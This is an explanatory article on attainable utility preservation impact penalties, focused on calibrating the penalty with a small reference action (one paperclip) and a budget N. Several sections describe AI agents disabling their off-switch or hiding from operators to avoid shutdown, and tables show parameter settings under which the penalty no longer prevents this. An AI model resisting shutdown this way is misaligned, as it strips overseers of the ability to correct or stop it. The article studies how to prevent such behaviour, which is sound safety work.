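# Setting an AI agent's allowed impact by comparison with a small reference action

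## Why an impact penalty needs a unit of measurement

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting how much an artificial agent disturbs its surroundings while doing a job. A formula gives each action a number for its impact, and the designer subtracts that number from the agent's score so that the agent favors less disruptive plans. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed AUP in a September 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He said he was not claiming it was "presently AGI-safe", meaning safe to rely on for an AI with general, human-like competence.

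Suppose the formula works and gives a designer the number 6 for a planned action. She now has to decide whether 6 is too much. If she is too strict, the agent stops doing useful work, because nearly every useful act changes something. If she is too lenient, the penalty no longer deters damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes both failures and calls the right setting crucial. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still lists the lack of a principled way to choose the penalty's weight among AUP's main limitations.

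### Side effects and penalties

In this literature, an agent is a program that picks actions to maximize a score. The score usually comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. In the 2018 post, it comes from a utility function, which grades a whole history of actions and observations. Either way, the agent gives no weight to anything the score leaves out. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) imagines an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards.

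Lindner and colleagues use "side effect" for effects that would remain even if the agent had found the best possible behaviour for its reward function. The fault is then in the goal as written, so further training towards that goal will not remove it.

A designer could try to write down everything the agent must leave alone, but the list has no end. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the list. In the general form that Lindner and colleagues give, the agent maximizes

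specified reward − λ × (deviation from a baseline)

where the baseline is what would have happened under some default behaviour, and λ, a number of zero or more, sets how much each unit of deviation costs.

Physical change is an obvious but poor unit for measuring the deviation, because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such proposals, retells an argument in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing all humans would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, so a penalty measured in mass would wrongly rank it as the smaller impact.

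### Counting what the agent could still do

AUP instead counts changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals. The attainable utility of a goal is how well the agent could achieve it by acting optimally from its present position. Someone at home can reach the airport within the hour, but she can't once she has set off on a long hike. Her attainable utility for "reach the airport soon" has then fallen, whether or not she wanted to fly. This example comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which gave AUP its simplest formula.

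The designer supplies a set of goals, called the auxiliary set, and the penalty tracks the attainable utility of each. The set need not contain the goal she has in mind. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, thirty at a time by default, and report that as few as five sufficed in their gridworlds (small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square). They attribute this to different goals depending on the same means. Spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs its products. Damage to the designer's true, unstated goal will therefore tend to affect several of the stated ones.

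The formula also needs a point of comparison, and for this AUP uses the null action, the action of doing nothing. The AUP penalty of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the null action and Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal *i* after the agent takes action *a*. The formula adds up, across all the auxiliary goals, the absolute difference between how well the agent could do after acting and how well it could do after doing nothing.

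A factory robot with three auxiliary goals makes this concrete. The figures are invented.

| Attainable utility of | after doing nothing | after fetching a box | after knocking over the paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeping the floor clean | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| stacking pallets | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| making widgets | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **AUP penalty** | **0** | **0.5** | **6** |

The penalty drops the sign so that it also applies when an agent becomes more able to do things, as it would by avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. A switched-off agent achieves nothing, so its attainable utilities after the null action are close to zero. Hiding from the operators raises all of them, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero for hiding.

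Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch within the first two steps. An AUP agent that planned several steps ahead left the switch alone, but the same agent disabled it when penalized only for losses. The rule also applies to agents that accumulate money or computing power, since these make almost any goal easier to achieve.

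### Why 6 could as well be 60

Suppose the designer in the paint example multiplies the rewards for all three auxiliary goals by ten, so that a clean floor earns ten points instead of one. The best way to keep a floor clean stays the same, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how the plans rank. But the attainable utilities after doing nothing are now 80, 60 and 40, and the penalty for the spill rises from 6 to 60, even though the spill itself is the same.

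The agent's behaviour can still change with how we choose to count impact, even though that choice doesn't reflect any fact about the paint. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for doing the job, and the only route runs through the paint. With a penalty of 6, the trip is worth 4 points, which is more than the 0 for staying put, so the robot goes and spills the paint. With a penalty of 60, it stays where it is.

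Turner and colleagues prove in general that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a positive constant *c* and adding any constant to them makes the penalty exactly *c* times as large. The added constant cancels in the subtraction within the penalty. The main reward can also be rescaled, but if the designer multiplies it by *c*, she must multiply λ by *c* as well to keep the agent's behaviour the same. The main reward and the penalty subtracted from it therefore each have an arbitrary scale, so Lindner and colleagues say that λ must in general also handle a "unit-conversion" between them.

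*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), which proposes a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown, confines every auxiliary utility to the range from 0 to 1 and averages the changes, so the penalty also lies between 0 and 1. The penalty can then no longer be multiplied by ten, but it is still unclear whether 0.2 is a lot. Nayebi can leave that open because he weights the impact term so heavily that ordinary task reward cannot outweigh it. A designer who wants to permit *some* impact in exchange for useful work still needs to know how much impact a penalty of 0.2 represents.

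The size of the penalty also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary goal that gives one point for every step the agent remains switched on, with later points discounted by a factor γ, below one, for each step of delay. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch in one of the first two steps. If the effects of inaction are calculated only one step ahead, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable it on the next step. If they are calculated all the way to shutdown, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 250 when γ is 0.996, the default in their experiments.

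Worse, changing the horizon also changes how large penalties are relative to one another. Turner and colleagues found that at low values of γ, which make the penalty short-sighted, merely moving around drew a substantial penalty because the attainable utilities depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings.

The penalty also depends on how many goals are in the auxiliary set and which ones they are. Each goal adds a term to the sum, so a longer list tends to give a larger penalty. Turner and colleagues use this sum, while Lindner and colleagues, restating the method, divide it by the number of goals. With thirty goals, the sum is thirty times the average for the same action by the same agent. Removing the clean floor from the table above lowers the penalty for the spill from 6 to 1.

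Researchers have therefore not used the same setting in every case. When Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared several impact penalties in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), they searched for the best-performing scaling parameter separately for each penalty in each environment. That is workable in a simulation, where a bad setting only means doing another run.

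Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same factor changes the penalties but not the ratio between them. In the table, knocking over the paint has 12 times the penalty of fetching a box. If the auxiliary rewards were all ten times larger, the two penalties would be 60 and 5, and the ratio would still be 12. Turner and colleagues prove that when the designer divides one action's penalty by another's, any factor common to all the auxiliary rewards cancels.

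The proof covers only a common factor. The formula also implies, though the paper does not state it, that rescaling a single goal can change the ratio. If only the clean-floor rewards are multiplied by ten, the spill scores 51 while fetching the box still scores 0.5, so the ratio rises from 12 to 102. Division removes the arbitrary size of the whole set of goals, but the designer is still responsible for their relative weights.

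### The zero point and the unit

Dividing by another action's penalty introduces a second special action, which is easy to confuse with the first. The first is the null action, which sets the zero point because impact is measured as a difference from it. The result is then divided by the penalty of the reference action, a designated mundane act, so that penalty sets the size of one unit. Heights on a map similarly use sea level as the zero and the metre as the unit, and changing the unit would not correct an error in sea level.

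The null action cannot also serve as the reference action, because its penalty is zero by construction and the reference action's penalty is used as a divisor. The reference action must therefore have some effect, however small. The null action need not be something the agent can do. In Nayebi's design, it appears only in the penalty calculation and is not among the agent's available actions.

Mistakes in the two choices have different consequences. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always safe: an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. With inaction as the zero point, competent steering then counts as a large deviation, namely the deviation from a wreck. No choice of unit repairs this, since the error is already in the differences before anyone divides them. A badly chosen reference action does a more limited kind of harm. In any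 given situation it divides all the penalties by the same wrong number, so the actions keep their order from least to most impact. What shifts is how many of them the agent may take. (This contrast follows from the formula; none of these authors draws it.)

The terminology is confusing. Turner and colleagues call the null action a "no-op", while Overman and Bayati call it the "baseline action", which a newcomer could easily mistake for the reference action. Turner and colleagues describe the reference action only as "some mild action" whose penalty the designer may use for scaling.

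Turner judged in 2018 that working out a sensible scale directly would be "nigh impossible", so he based his unit on a small, well-understood act. One unit is the AUP penalty for making a single paperclip with a device built for the purpose. The designer then states the agent's allowance as a whole number of units.

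## Computing the impact unit and the budget

The device in *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses a tiny amount of energy to make a paperclip when it receives a signal. Sending that signal is the reference action, and its penalty is the impact unit, which Turner writes as ImpactUnit. The agent calculates this penalty at each time step by predicting how sending the signal now would change its attainable utilities, so it doesn't have to make any paperclips to find the unit.

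### What goes into a penalty

The 2018 post computes the penalty a little differently from the 2019 formula. Every utility function in it gives a score between 0 and 1, so every attainable utility also lies between 0 and 1. For an agent that someone has switched off, it is 0. The penalty is a weighted sum:

Penalty(a) = Σᵤ w(u) × |Qᵤ(inaction) − Qᵤ(action)|

In this formula, *u* runs over the goals in the auxiliary set, Qᵤ is the expected attainable utility of goal *u*, and w(u) is that goal's weight. The weights add to no more than 1. On this scale, a penalty of 6, like the factory robot's, cannot occur. In the full theory, the auxiliary set contains every utility function a computer could calculate, and w(u) is 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length of the program for *u*, so simpler goals count more. No agent could run that calculation, and Turner's worked examples use three or four goals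 with equal weights.

"Inaction" and "action" in the formula stand for whole courses of events, because Turner wants the penalty to register effects that take time to appear. The agent therefore imagines waiting out the rest of its plan before it compares. He gives the example of a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down:

| Action | The agent compares | with |
|---|---|---|
| open the door | waiting three steps | opening, then waiting two |
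| walk across | opening, then waiting two | opening, walking, then waiting one |
| sit down | opening, walking, then waiting one | opening, walking, sitting |

Each comparison starts where the previous one ended, so by the triangle inequality the three penalties add up to at least the difference in the agent's attainable utilities between doing nothing and completing the plan. A limit on the sum therefore also limits that difference, though Turner doesn't put it this way.

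Turner uses the same inequality to show that splitting actions into finer steps can raise the total penalty but never lower it. Suppose an agent leaves a room and comes back, and its attainable utilities fall by 0.3 on the way out and recover on the way in. The penalty is 0 if the round trip counts as one action, but 0.6 if it counts as two. The unit stays the same because the signal to the paperclip device is still a single action. An agent with finer actions will therefore tend to use up a given number of units sooner.

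The imagined waiting can also affect when an agent acts. In one of Turner's gridworlds, a dog moves across the agent's route to its goal. Stepping into the dog's path and then stopping would harm the dog, so the step carries a penalty even when the agent plans to keep walking. The AUP agent held back until near the end of its plan, when little imagined waiting was left to count toward the penalty.

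Some effects, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities, fade during the wait. To account for them, Turner suggests that the agent also compute an immediate penalty right after the action, then count the larger of that and the long-term penalty described above. An action with both kinds of effect is then penalized only for the larger one, so Turner proposes halving N to compensate. Halving is enough because the larger of two numbers is always at least half their sum.

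The unit uses only the immediate penalty, which isolates the resources that the paperclip consumes and leaves out noise from the long-term penalty. Turner expects most actions to change the chance of a later shutdown at least very slightly, and that change appears in their long-term penalties. An act that consumes exactly as much as the paperclip could therefore score more than one unit.

### Subtracting the scaled penalties

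The agent grades each plan with a modified utility function:

u′(plan) = u(plan) − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N × ImpactUnit)

The first term, u(plan), is the outcome's score, between 0 and 1, under the designer's stated goal. The sum runs over the actions aₖ in the plan, and N, a whole number, is how many impact units the designer allows. The impact budget is N × ImpactUnit. Dividing each penalty by this budget gives a scaled penalty, expressed as a fraction of the budget, which the agent can subtract directly from utility.

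Suppose the unit is 0.001 and N is 100, so the budget is 0.1. An action with a penalty of 0.02 has the impact of twenty paperclips, uses a fifth of the budget, and lowers the plan's score by 0.2.

According to Turner, dividing the penalties by the unit adjusts them for the length of the planning horizon. He suspects that impacts then scale properly across actions, provided the horizon is reasonably long. The unit must also be above zero and not tampered with by the agent, and Turner adds several safeguards for this.

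### Past penalties and the epoch

A plan covers only the future, so u′ on its own would not count what the agent has already done. Turner gives the example of a button that the agent expects to yield 0.5 of utility, with a scaled penalty of 0.1 per press. The agent will never plan more than five presses, since the penalty for six would be 0.6. But if it presses once and nothing happens, its new plan leaves out the failed press, and pressing again still looks worth 0.4. If the presses keep failing, the agent will keep pressing indefinitely, or at least until its model of the button changes enough.

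To prevent this, the agent keeps a running total, PastImpacts, of the scaled penalties for its actions so far. It subtracts this total from the value of every plan that involves further action, but not from the value of doing nothing from now on. After one failed press, a second is worth 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3. After four, a fifth is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer it to stopping.

The exemption for inaction is essential because if the agent subtracted the total from every plan, including inaction, the total would cancel out of the comparison and the agent would go on pressing. With the exemption, any further action has to gain more utility than the old and new penalties combined.

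The agent can stop in the middle of a plan that it preferred at the start, because the penalty for its past actions no longer counts once all the remaining steps are inaction. Turner states a theorem that every plan keeps its value when the agent re-evaluates it partway through, as long as the unit stays constant, but by his own definition the theorem fails in this case. Suppose a first task brings 0.4 of utility and a second brings another 0.35, and each has a scaled penalty of 0.3. At the outset, doing both is worth 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15 and doing only the first is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the agent sets out to do both. Once it has finished the first, stopping is worth the full 0.4 and going on is still worth 0.15, so it stops. (The example is not Turner's, but it follows from his definition.) Stopping early is a cautious error, unless a half-finished job is worse than none.

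Turner divides time into epochs (of 100 years, for example), each far longer than the period over which the designer wants the agent to plan. At each time step, the agent finds the best plan for the rest of the current epoch and takes its first action. When a new epoch begins, PastImpacts returns to zero and the agent has its full budget again. N is therefore an allowance per epoch, and an agent that runs for ten epochs could use ten budgets.

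Turner lists the epoch among the flaws of his proposal. As the epoch nears its end, less waiting time remains, so the penalty captures less of an action's long-term impact, and an agent might delay harmful actions until then. An endless epoch wouldn't easily solve this, because he expects the paperclip's long-term penalty would then shrink to zero.

### The budget as a ceiling

Doing nothing carries no penalty and always scores at least 0. Acting can never score more than 1 before penalties. If an action's scaled penalty is above 1, its plan must therefore score below 0, even if it achieves the goal perfectly. Later actions cannot repair this, because every term in the sum is zero or more. The agent will therefore never take an action for which

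Penalty(a) > N × ImpactUnit

This is Corollary 1 in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. It also explains why Turner assigns a fixed scaled penalty of 1.01 to actions he wants to forbid outright, since anything above 1 is enough.

The argument extends from single actions to the whole epoch. The agent keeps acting only if the gain exceeds the penalties already accumulated plus the new ones. Since the gain is at most 1, no action beats inaction once the scaled penalties add up to 1. Turner therefore describes the budget as provably constraining the agent to N impacts the size of the reference action. The guarantee applies to penalties as the agent's own model predicts them, so the agent doesn't count consequences the model misses.

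The ceiling also stops working if the designer sets it too high. All attainable utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no goal's attainable utility can change by more than 1. The weights add up to at most 1, so a single action's penalty, which is the weighted sum of these changes, can't exceed 1 however destructive the action is (Turner's Lemma 1).

The lemma implies that if the budget is 1 or more, no single action can have a penalty above it, so Corollary 1 no longer rules anything out. The post doesn't mention this. A designer who raises N reaches this point when N equals 1/ImpactUnit, which is 1,000 for a unit of 0.001 and 2 for a unit of 0.5. She can't tell from N alone how close she is, because an allowance of ten units is 1% of the largest possible penalty with the first unit and five times that penalty with the second.

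A budget above 1 still has some effect. Penalties add up over a plan, so a long series of disruptive actions can exceed the budget. Even a single action within the budget has to gain enough utility to outweigh its penalty.

### The budget as a rate of exchange

Most plans gain much less than a full point of utility. Let *g* be the utility that a plan gains over doing nothing, and suppose the account is empty. The plan beats inaction only if *g* is larger than its total scaled penalty. Multiplying both sides by the budget gives

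total penalty < g × N × ImpactUnit

If the designer sets a budget of 100 paperclips' worth of impact, the agent will therefore accept up to 50 paperclips' worth for a plan that gains 0.5 and up to one for a plan that gains 0.01. Only a plan that takes the goal from complete failure to complete success can use the full 100.

For all other plans, the budget determines how much impact the agent will accept per unit of utility. It discourages large disturbances for small improvements, even when those disturbances are well below the ceiling.

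Writing under his forum name, Turner returned to these two roles in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), where he calls the allowance R. As a constraint, R is a search radius, and the agent picks the highest-scoring plan among those whose impact is R or less. As a scaling factor, R is an exchange rate between impact and utility, and the agent picks the plan that maximizes utility − impact/R. The 2018 formula uses the allowance as a scaling factor, with N × ImpactUnit in place of R.

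The two rules can choose differently with the same allowance. Take a budget of 0.1 and two invented plans, in a situation where inaction scores 0:

| Plan | Utility | Penalty | Within the radius? | Utility minus scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.30 | 0.01 | yes | 0.20 |
| rough | 0.35 | 0.08 | yes | −0.45 |

The agent picks the rough plan under the constraint, because both plans fit within the budget and the rough one scores higher. With the scaled penalty, it picks the careful plan and ranks the rough one below doing nothing.

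TurnTrout proves that the agent switches to a higher-scoring, higher-impact plan once the budget R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. The rough plan adds 0.07 of penalty for 0.05 of utility, so the budget would have to exceed 1.4. The ceiling on single actions disappears once the budget passes 1, so it would already be gone before the agent switched to the rough plan.

The choice between two plans depends on how much more one achieves for its extra impact, so the average return per unit of impact can mislead. In an example from the same post, mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour and delivering newspapers pays $45 for four. Someone who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn, even though the paper route averages $11.25 an hour, because the route's three extra hours bring in only $25 more, or about $8.33 an hour. An agent with a scaled penalty weighs impact the same way,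 so it may reject a plan that comfortably beats inaction if a lower-impact plan achieves nearly as much.

In a comment on Turner's post, Donald Hobson preferred the constraint. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which would outweigh its penalty at almost any exchange rate. Turner replied that utility lies between 0 and 1, so no such plan exists. That is right for his formula, but it makes the ceiling on impact depend on the limit on utility as much as on the budget. If a designer applies the same division to a reward with no upper limit, it still sets an exchange rate between reward and impact, but it no longer puts a ceiling on impact.

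### Knocking over the paint

Turner works through two small examples by hand, both with N = 1 and a unit of 0.5. In the first, an agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, enter the closet for good, or knock over the bucket, which paints the neighboring square. The four auxiliary goals, each weighted 1/4, are that the square is painted, that the square is not painted, that the agent is in the closet, and that the agent is not in the closet. The agent's own goal is for the square to be painted.

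If the agent does nothing, all four goals remain attainable, since it can still bring about either outcome for the paint and either outcome for the closet. If it knocks over the bucket, it can no longer attain an unpainted square, so that goal falls from 1 to 0 while the other three stay the same. The penalty is therefore 1/4. Dividing by the budget of 0.5 gives a scaled penalty of 1/2, and the plan scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent knocks over the bucket.

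Entering the closet makes two goals unattainable: being outside the closet and painting the square. This action has a penalty of 1/2 and a scaled penalty of 1. It does not advance the agent's goal, so it scores −1. After painting, the agent does nothing more.

Turner stops there, but the same calculation with smaller units shows how much the result depends on the reference action:

| Impact unit | N | Budget | Scaled penalty for painting | Net utility | Result |
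|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | paints |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | ties with inaction |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | −0.25 | does nothing |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | paints |

The spill has a penalty of 1/4 in every row. When the unit falls to 0.25, painting uses the entire budget and the agent is indifferent between painting and waiting. At 0.2, Corollary 1 rules out painting. Allowing a second unit makes painting possible again, because the unit and N affect the agent's choice only through their product.

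A unit of 0.5 is also far too big for a real paperclip. It is half of the largest possible penalty and equals the penalty for shutting oneself in a closet forever. Turner presumably chose it to keep the arithmetic simple, but it makes even N = 1 a generous allowance.

### Disabling the off-switch

In the second example, a human may shut the agent off. The agent starts in the leftmost of three squares. It can move, do nothing, shut itself down, or disable its off-switch. The three auxiliary goals are to be in the left square, to be in the center square, and to be in the right square, each with a weight of 1/3. After a shutdown, the agent can't attain any of these goals.

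In one version, the agent's goal is to be in the right square, and the human is certain to shut it off unless it disables the switch. If the agent does nothing, all three attainable utilities will be 0. If it disables the switch, all three will be 1. The penalty for disabling is therefore 1, the largest that Lemma 1 allows. The post mistakenly gives 19/20, which belongs to an earlier version in which the human is 95% likely to shut the agent off.

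Disabling the switch also lets the agent reach the right square, which raises its utility from 0 to 1. If we leave out any penalties for the moves that follow, the result depends on N as follows:

| N | Budget | Scaled penalty for disabling | Net utility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | accepts shutdown |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ties |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | disables the switch |

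Turner gives only the case N = 1, where the correction does not change the result. The other two rows follow from his formula. At N = 2 the budget reaches 1 and the ceiling no longer rules out any single action. At N = 3 the agent disables its off-switch, and the penalty counts as two reference actions out of an allowed three.

Turner's general result is Theorem 3. Suppose that avoiding shutdown is the best action for the agent's original goal, and that the agent expects to gain a further utility U if nobody disables it. The theorem says that the agent will accept shutdown whenever

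U < Penalty(avoiding shutdown) / (N × ImpactUnit)

Since utility is at most 1, every agent accepts shutdown when the right-hand side is above 1. The theorem covers anything in the environment that might disable the agent, whether or not anyone designed it as an off-switch.

What if the agent thinks that a shutdown is unlikely? Let *p* be the chance that the human shuts it off before it reaches the right square. Disabling the switch raises its chance of arriving from 1 − p to 1, a gain of *p*. The penalty is also *p*, because the three attainable utilities each rise by that amount. The scaled penalty is p/(0.5 × N), which is larger than the gain when N is 1 and smaller when N is 3, whatever the value of *p*. (The calculation is not in the post, and it again leaves out any penalties for moving.)

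At *p* = 0.001 and N = 1, the penalty for disabling is 0.001, far below the budget of 0.5, so the ceiling would allow it. The exchange rate still prevents disabling, because the agent would lose 0.002 to gain 0.001.

Turner also considers an agent that at first thinks a shutdown is only 0.1% likely, then sees the human reach for the switch. It now expects to be shut down if it does nothing, so it measures the penalty for disabling the switch against that expectation. The penalty is now close to 1 and the scaled penalty close to 2, and the agent still leaves the switch alone.

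Turner thinks that with conservative values of N and the unit, the scaled penalty for avoiding shutdown will almost always be far above 1. This requires the penalty for avoiding shutdown to be many times that of the reference action. In his example, disabling the switch has only twice the penalty of the reference action, so the agent prefers shutdown only if N is 1. If the reference action had a penalty of 0.001, the ratio would be 1,000, and the agent would prefer shutdown at any N up to 999.

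## Choosing the reference action

In the off-switch example, the agent's choice depends on how disabling the switch compares with the reference action, so picking that action matters as much as picking N. *Towards a New Impact Measure* doesn't list requirements for the reference action, but Turner's remarks about the paperclip imply four. The action should have a small penalty above zero. The agent should be able to take it at every time step, and people should understand and accept what it does. It should also use up resources that other actions use.

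### Testing the paperclip

The reference action must have a small penalty because the agent's impact budget is N times that penalty. Turner argues that making one paperclip is small enough, since the agent can still do many other things with its remaining energy. An agent that had turned the planet into paperclips would need a long time to undo it and would never get the energy back.

Whether the paperclip's penalty is above zero depends on the auxiliary set. In Turner's paint example, the four goals concern only a painted square and a closet. Making a paperclip leaves all four exactly as attainable as before, so its penalty there would be zero. A designer who wants to measure in paperclips therefore needs at least some auxiliary goals that energy or metal would help with. (Turner simply assigns the unit a value of 0.5 in that example, so the problem doesn't come up.)

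Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a more extreme case in comments on the post. Suppose every auxiliary goal values intact vases and flowerpots, each in a different proportion, and all the vases and flowerpots are already broken beyond repair. Even with infinitely many such goals, no action will ever have a penalty, because nothing the agent does makes any of them more or less attainable. Turner agreed that this was possible, but he suspected that many finite sets would still work in the real world, because so many goals depend on the agent's general power to get things done.

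The agent recalculates the unit at each step, so the reference action must always be available. "Move one square to the left" would be a poor choice, because it has no effect when a wall is in the way. Sending a signal to a device is better, as long as the device has power and the signal reaches it. If the device breaks, the signal has almost no effect and the unit falls towards zero. The budget falls with it, so the agent becomes too cautious to do its job, but not more dangerous.

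People need to understand the reference action because the designer will declare that N such actions are acceptable. If the action is making one paperclip with a machine that does nothing else, she can judge whether making ten is acceptable. If it were ordering a paperclip from a supplier, she would also have to consider the supplier, the delivery driver and whatever the order led them to do.

The reference action needs to use a shared resource because the penalties for other acts are divided by its penalty. Turner concedes that small denominators in a utility function are generally bad, but thinks this one is fine because he expects it to vary along with the impacts it scales. If energy becomes scarce, every act that uses energy takes away more of what the agent could otherwise do. The penalty for making the paperclip then rises along with the penalties for those other acts, so the ratio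 stays about the same.

That reasoning doesn't cover acts whose impact has little to do with energy. Publishing a password uses almost none. If scarcity doubles the paperclip's penalty, it doubles the budget, and publishing the password then takes up half as large a share of the budget as before, although it does just as much harm. (This example and its conclusion are not in the post.)

The full auxiliary set, which contains every computable utility function, raises a related difficulty. Some of those functions penalize the agent for doing anything at all. Dividing by the reference action's penalty doesn't cancel this added amount, though Turner expects the unit to smooth it out because it should be the same for every action, including the reference action. Suppose the penalty for resource use is 0.001 for making a paperclip, the reference action, and 0.02 for another job. The job should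 count as 20 units. If these functions add 0.01 to each penalty, the totals are 0.011 and 0.03, and the job counts as only about 2.7 units. The larger the added amount, the closer every action comes to counting as one unit.

### Why the unit should err on the small side

The table compares three invented units, with N fixed at 10, for a modest job with a penalty of 0.02 and an action with the maximum penalty of 1.

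| Impact unit | Budget at N = 10 | Scaled penalty, modest job | Scaled penalty, largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.67 |

With the smallest unit, the agent won't do even the modest job. With the middle unit, it can do the job, and the worst action is still forbidden. With the largest unit, 0.15, the budget is above 1, so the budget doesn't rule out any single action, however destructive.

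If the unit is too small, the designer sees that the agent is idle and can raise N, but if it is too large, she may find out only from the damage. Turner therefore wants the unit to be at most the impact of one paperclip, even if it is often lower.

He suggests that the agent calculate the penalties of 50 similar actions and use the smallest nonzero one as the unit, in case a paperclip device happens to have an unusually large impact. The unit is then too large only if all 50 penalties are. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being too large, the chance that all 50 were would be 1 in 10^50.

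Similar actions are unlikely to be independent, though. If all 50 devices draw on the agent's own battery and the battery is nearly flat, all 50 penalties will be large at once. Taking the minimum protects the designer from one odd device much better than it protects her from odd circumstances. (Turner would also carry forward the smallest unit from earlier time steps, which helps with the latter.)

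The minimum can also be far too low. The rule discards penalties of exactly zero but keeps those just above it. If 49 devices have a penalty of 0.001 and a faulty one has 0.00001, the faulty one sets the unit and the budget shrinks a hundredfold. Shah thought the rule made it much more likely that the AI would be unable to do anything. Turner agreed that this was probably something to avoid. He said he had focused on making sure that nothing bad was allowed, and he didn't expect it to be too hard to loosen the rule safely. One way to do this, which isn't part of his proposal, would be to use the fifth-smallest of the 50 penalties, so that a few faulty devices couldn't shrink the budget.

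### Measuring the unit immediately

The unit uses only the reference action's immediate penalty, while every other action is assigned the larger of its immediate and long-term penalties. This makes the unit smaller whenever the reference action's long-term penalty is the larger one. Suppose that sending the signal has an immediate penalty of 0.001 and a long-term penalty of 0.003, because the operators become very slightly more likely to switch the agent off. With N at 10, the budget is 0.01, but it would be 0.03 if the unit also used the larger penalty. Under the 0.01 budget, actually making a paperclip would use three units, so the agent could make three paperclips instead of ten.

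Turner doesn't explain in detail why the risk of shutdown affects the long-term penalty more than the other, but his definitions suggest a reason. An attainable utility is what the agent would achieve if it pursued a given goal as well as it could. If that pursuit begins right after the action, it can include steps to prevent a shutdown, so a slightly more suspicious operator makes little difference. In the long-term calculation, the agent first waits out the rest of its plan, which gives the operator time to shut it down.

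Turner calls the unit "myopic" as a result. He thinks it should scale the use of resources properly but might not cover actions with delayed effects. Causing a slow leak and making a paperclip could use the same amount of energy today, but the designer can infer little from the paperclip about how large the penalty for the leak will be in ten years.

### Acts that look mundane

Acts that people find unremarkable don't always have small penalties. In the paint example, entering the one-way closet has twice the penalty of spilling the paint, even though most people would mind the spill more than a robot walking into a closet.

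A less contrived example comes from Turner, who contrasts making one algorithm slightly better at its task with writing a powerful optimization algorithm that the agent can apply almost anywhere. Both look like a few hours of typing to an observer, but the first barely changes how well the agent could achieve most goals, while the second makes it better able to achieve nearly all of them. Since "write a short program" could describe either, it would be a hazardous reference action, even though people do it every day.

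An act can also have a tiny penalty and still matter to people, because the formula uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in for ours. Another commenter on the post imagined an agent playing the board game go online against a friend. At the start of the game, the agent uses one action to replace the friend with a simple program, while the screen still shows the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat the friend, but an auxiliary goal that grades only what appears on the screen afterwards is as attainable as before, so the swap has no penalty under that goal.

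Turner replied that a goal that doesn't depend on who the opponent is would be unaffected by the difference anyway. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't help a designer whose auxiliary goals all happen to be of this kind. When she approves ten paperclips' worth of impact, she approves anything the agent can do for the same total penalty, though she has only considered the paperclips. A better reference action would not fix this, because the auxiliary set would still lack a goal that depends on the opponent's identity.

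### A longer planning horizon

The unit also changes as the agent and its situation change. Turner wants this, because a fixed number would soon be out of proportion to the penalties it was meant to scale.

His proviso that the horizon be reasonably long matters here. Suppose, in a simple invented model, that the agent calculates its attainable utilities over a horizon of *m* steps. Each auxiliary goal is scored by the share of those steps that the agent can spend on it, and the agent needs one step to recharge after making a paperclip. The impact unit is then 1/*m*. An errand that requires three steps of recharging has a penalty of 3/*m*, so it counts as three units at any horizon. But disabling the off-switch just before a shutdown that is otherwise certain has a penalty of 1 at any horizon, so it counts as *m* units.

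| Horizon *m* | Impact unit | Budget at N = 10 | Errand, in units | Disabling the switch, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 3 | 1,000 |

Disabling the off-switch falls within an allowance of ten paperclips when the horizon is five steps, but its measured impact is ten times the allowance when the horizon is a hundred steps. The paperclip unit works for acts that take up the agent's time in the same way as making a paperclip, but a short horizon makes the impact of avoiding shutdown look small.

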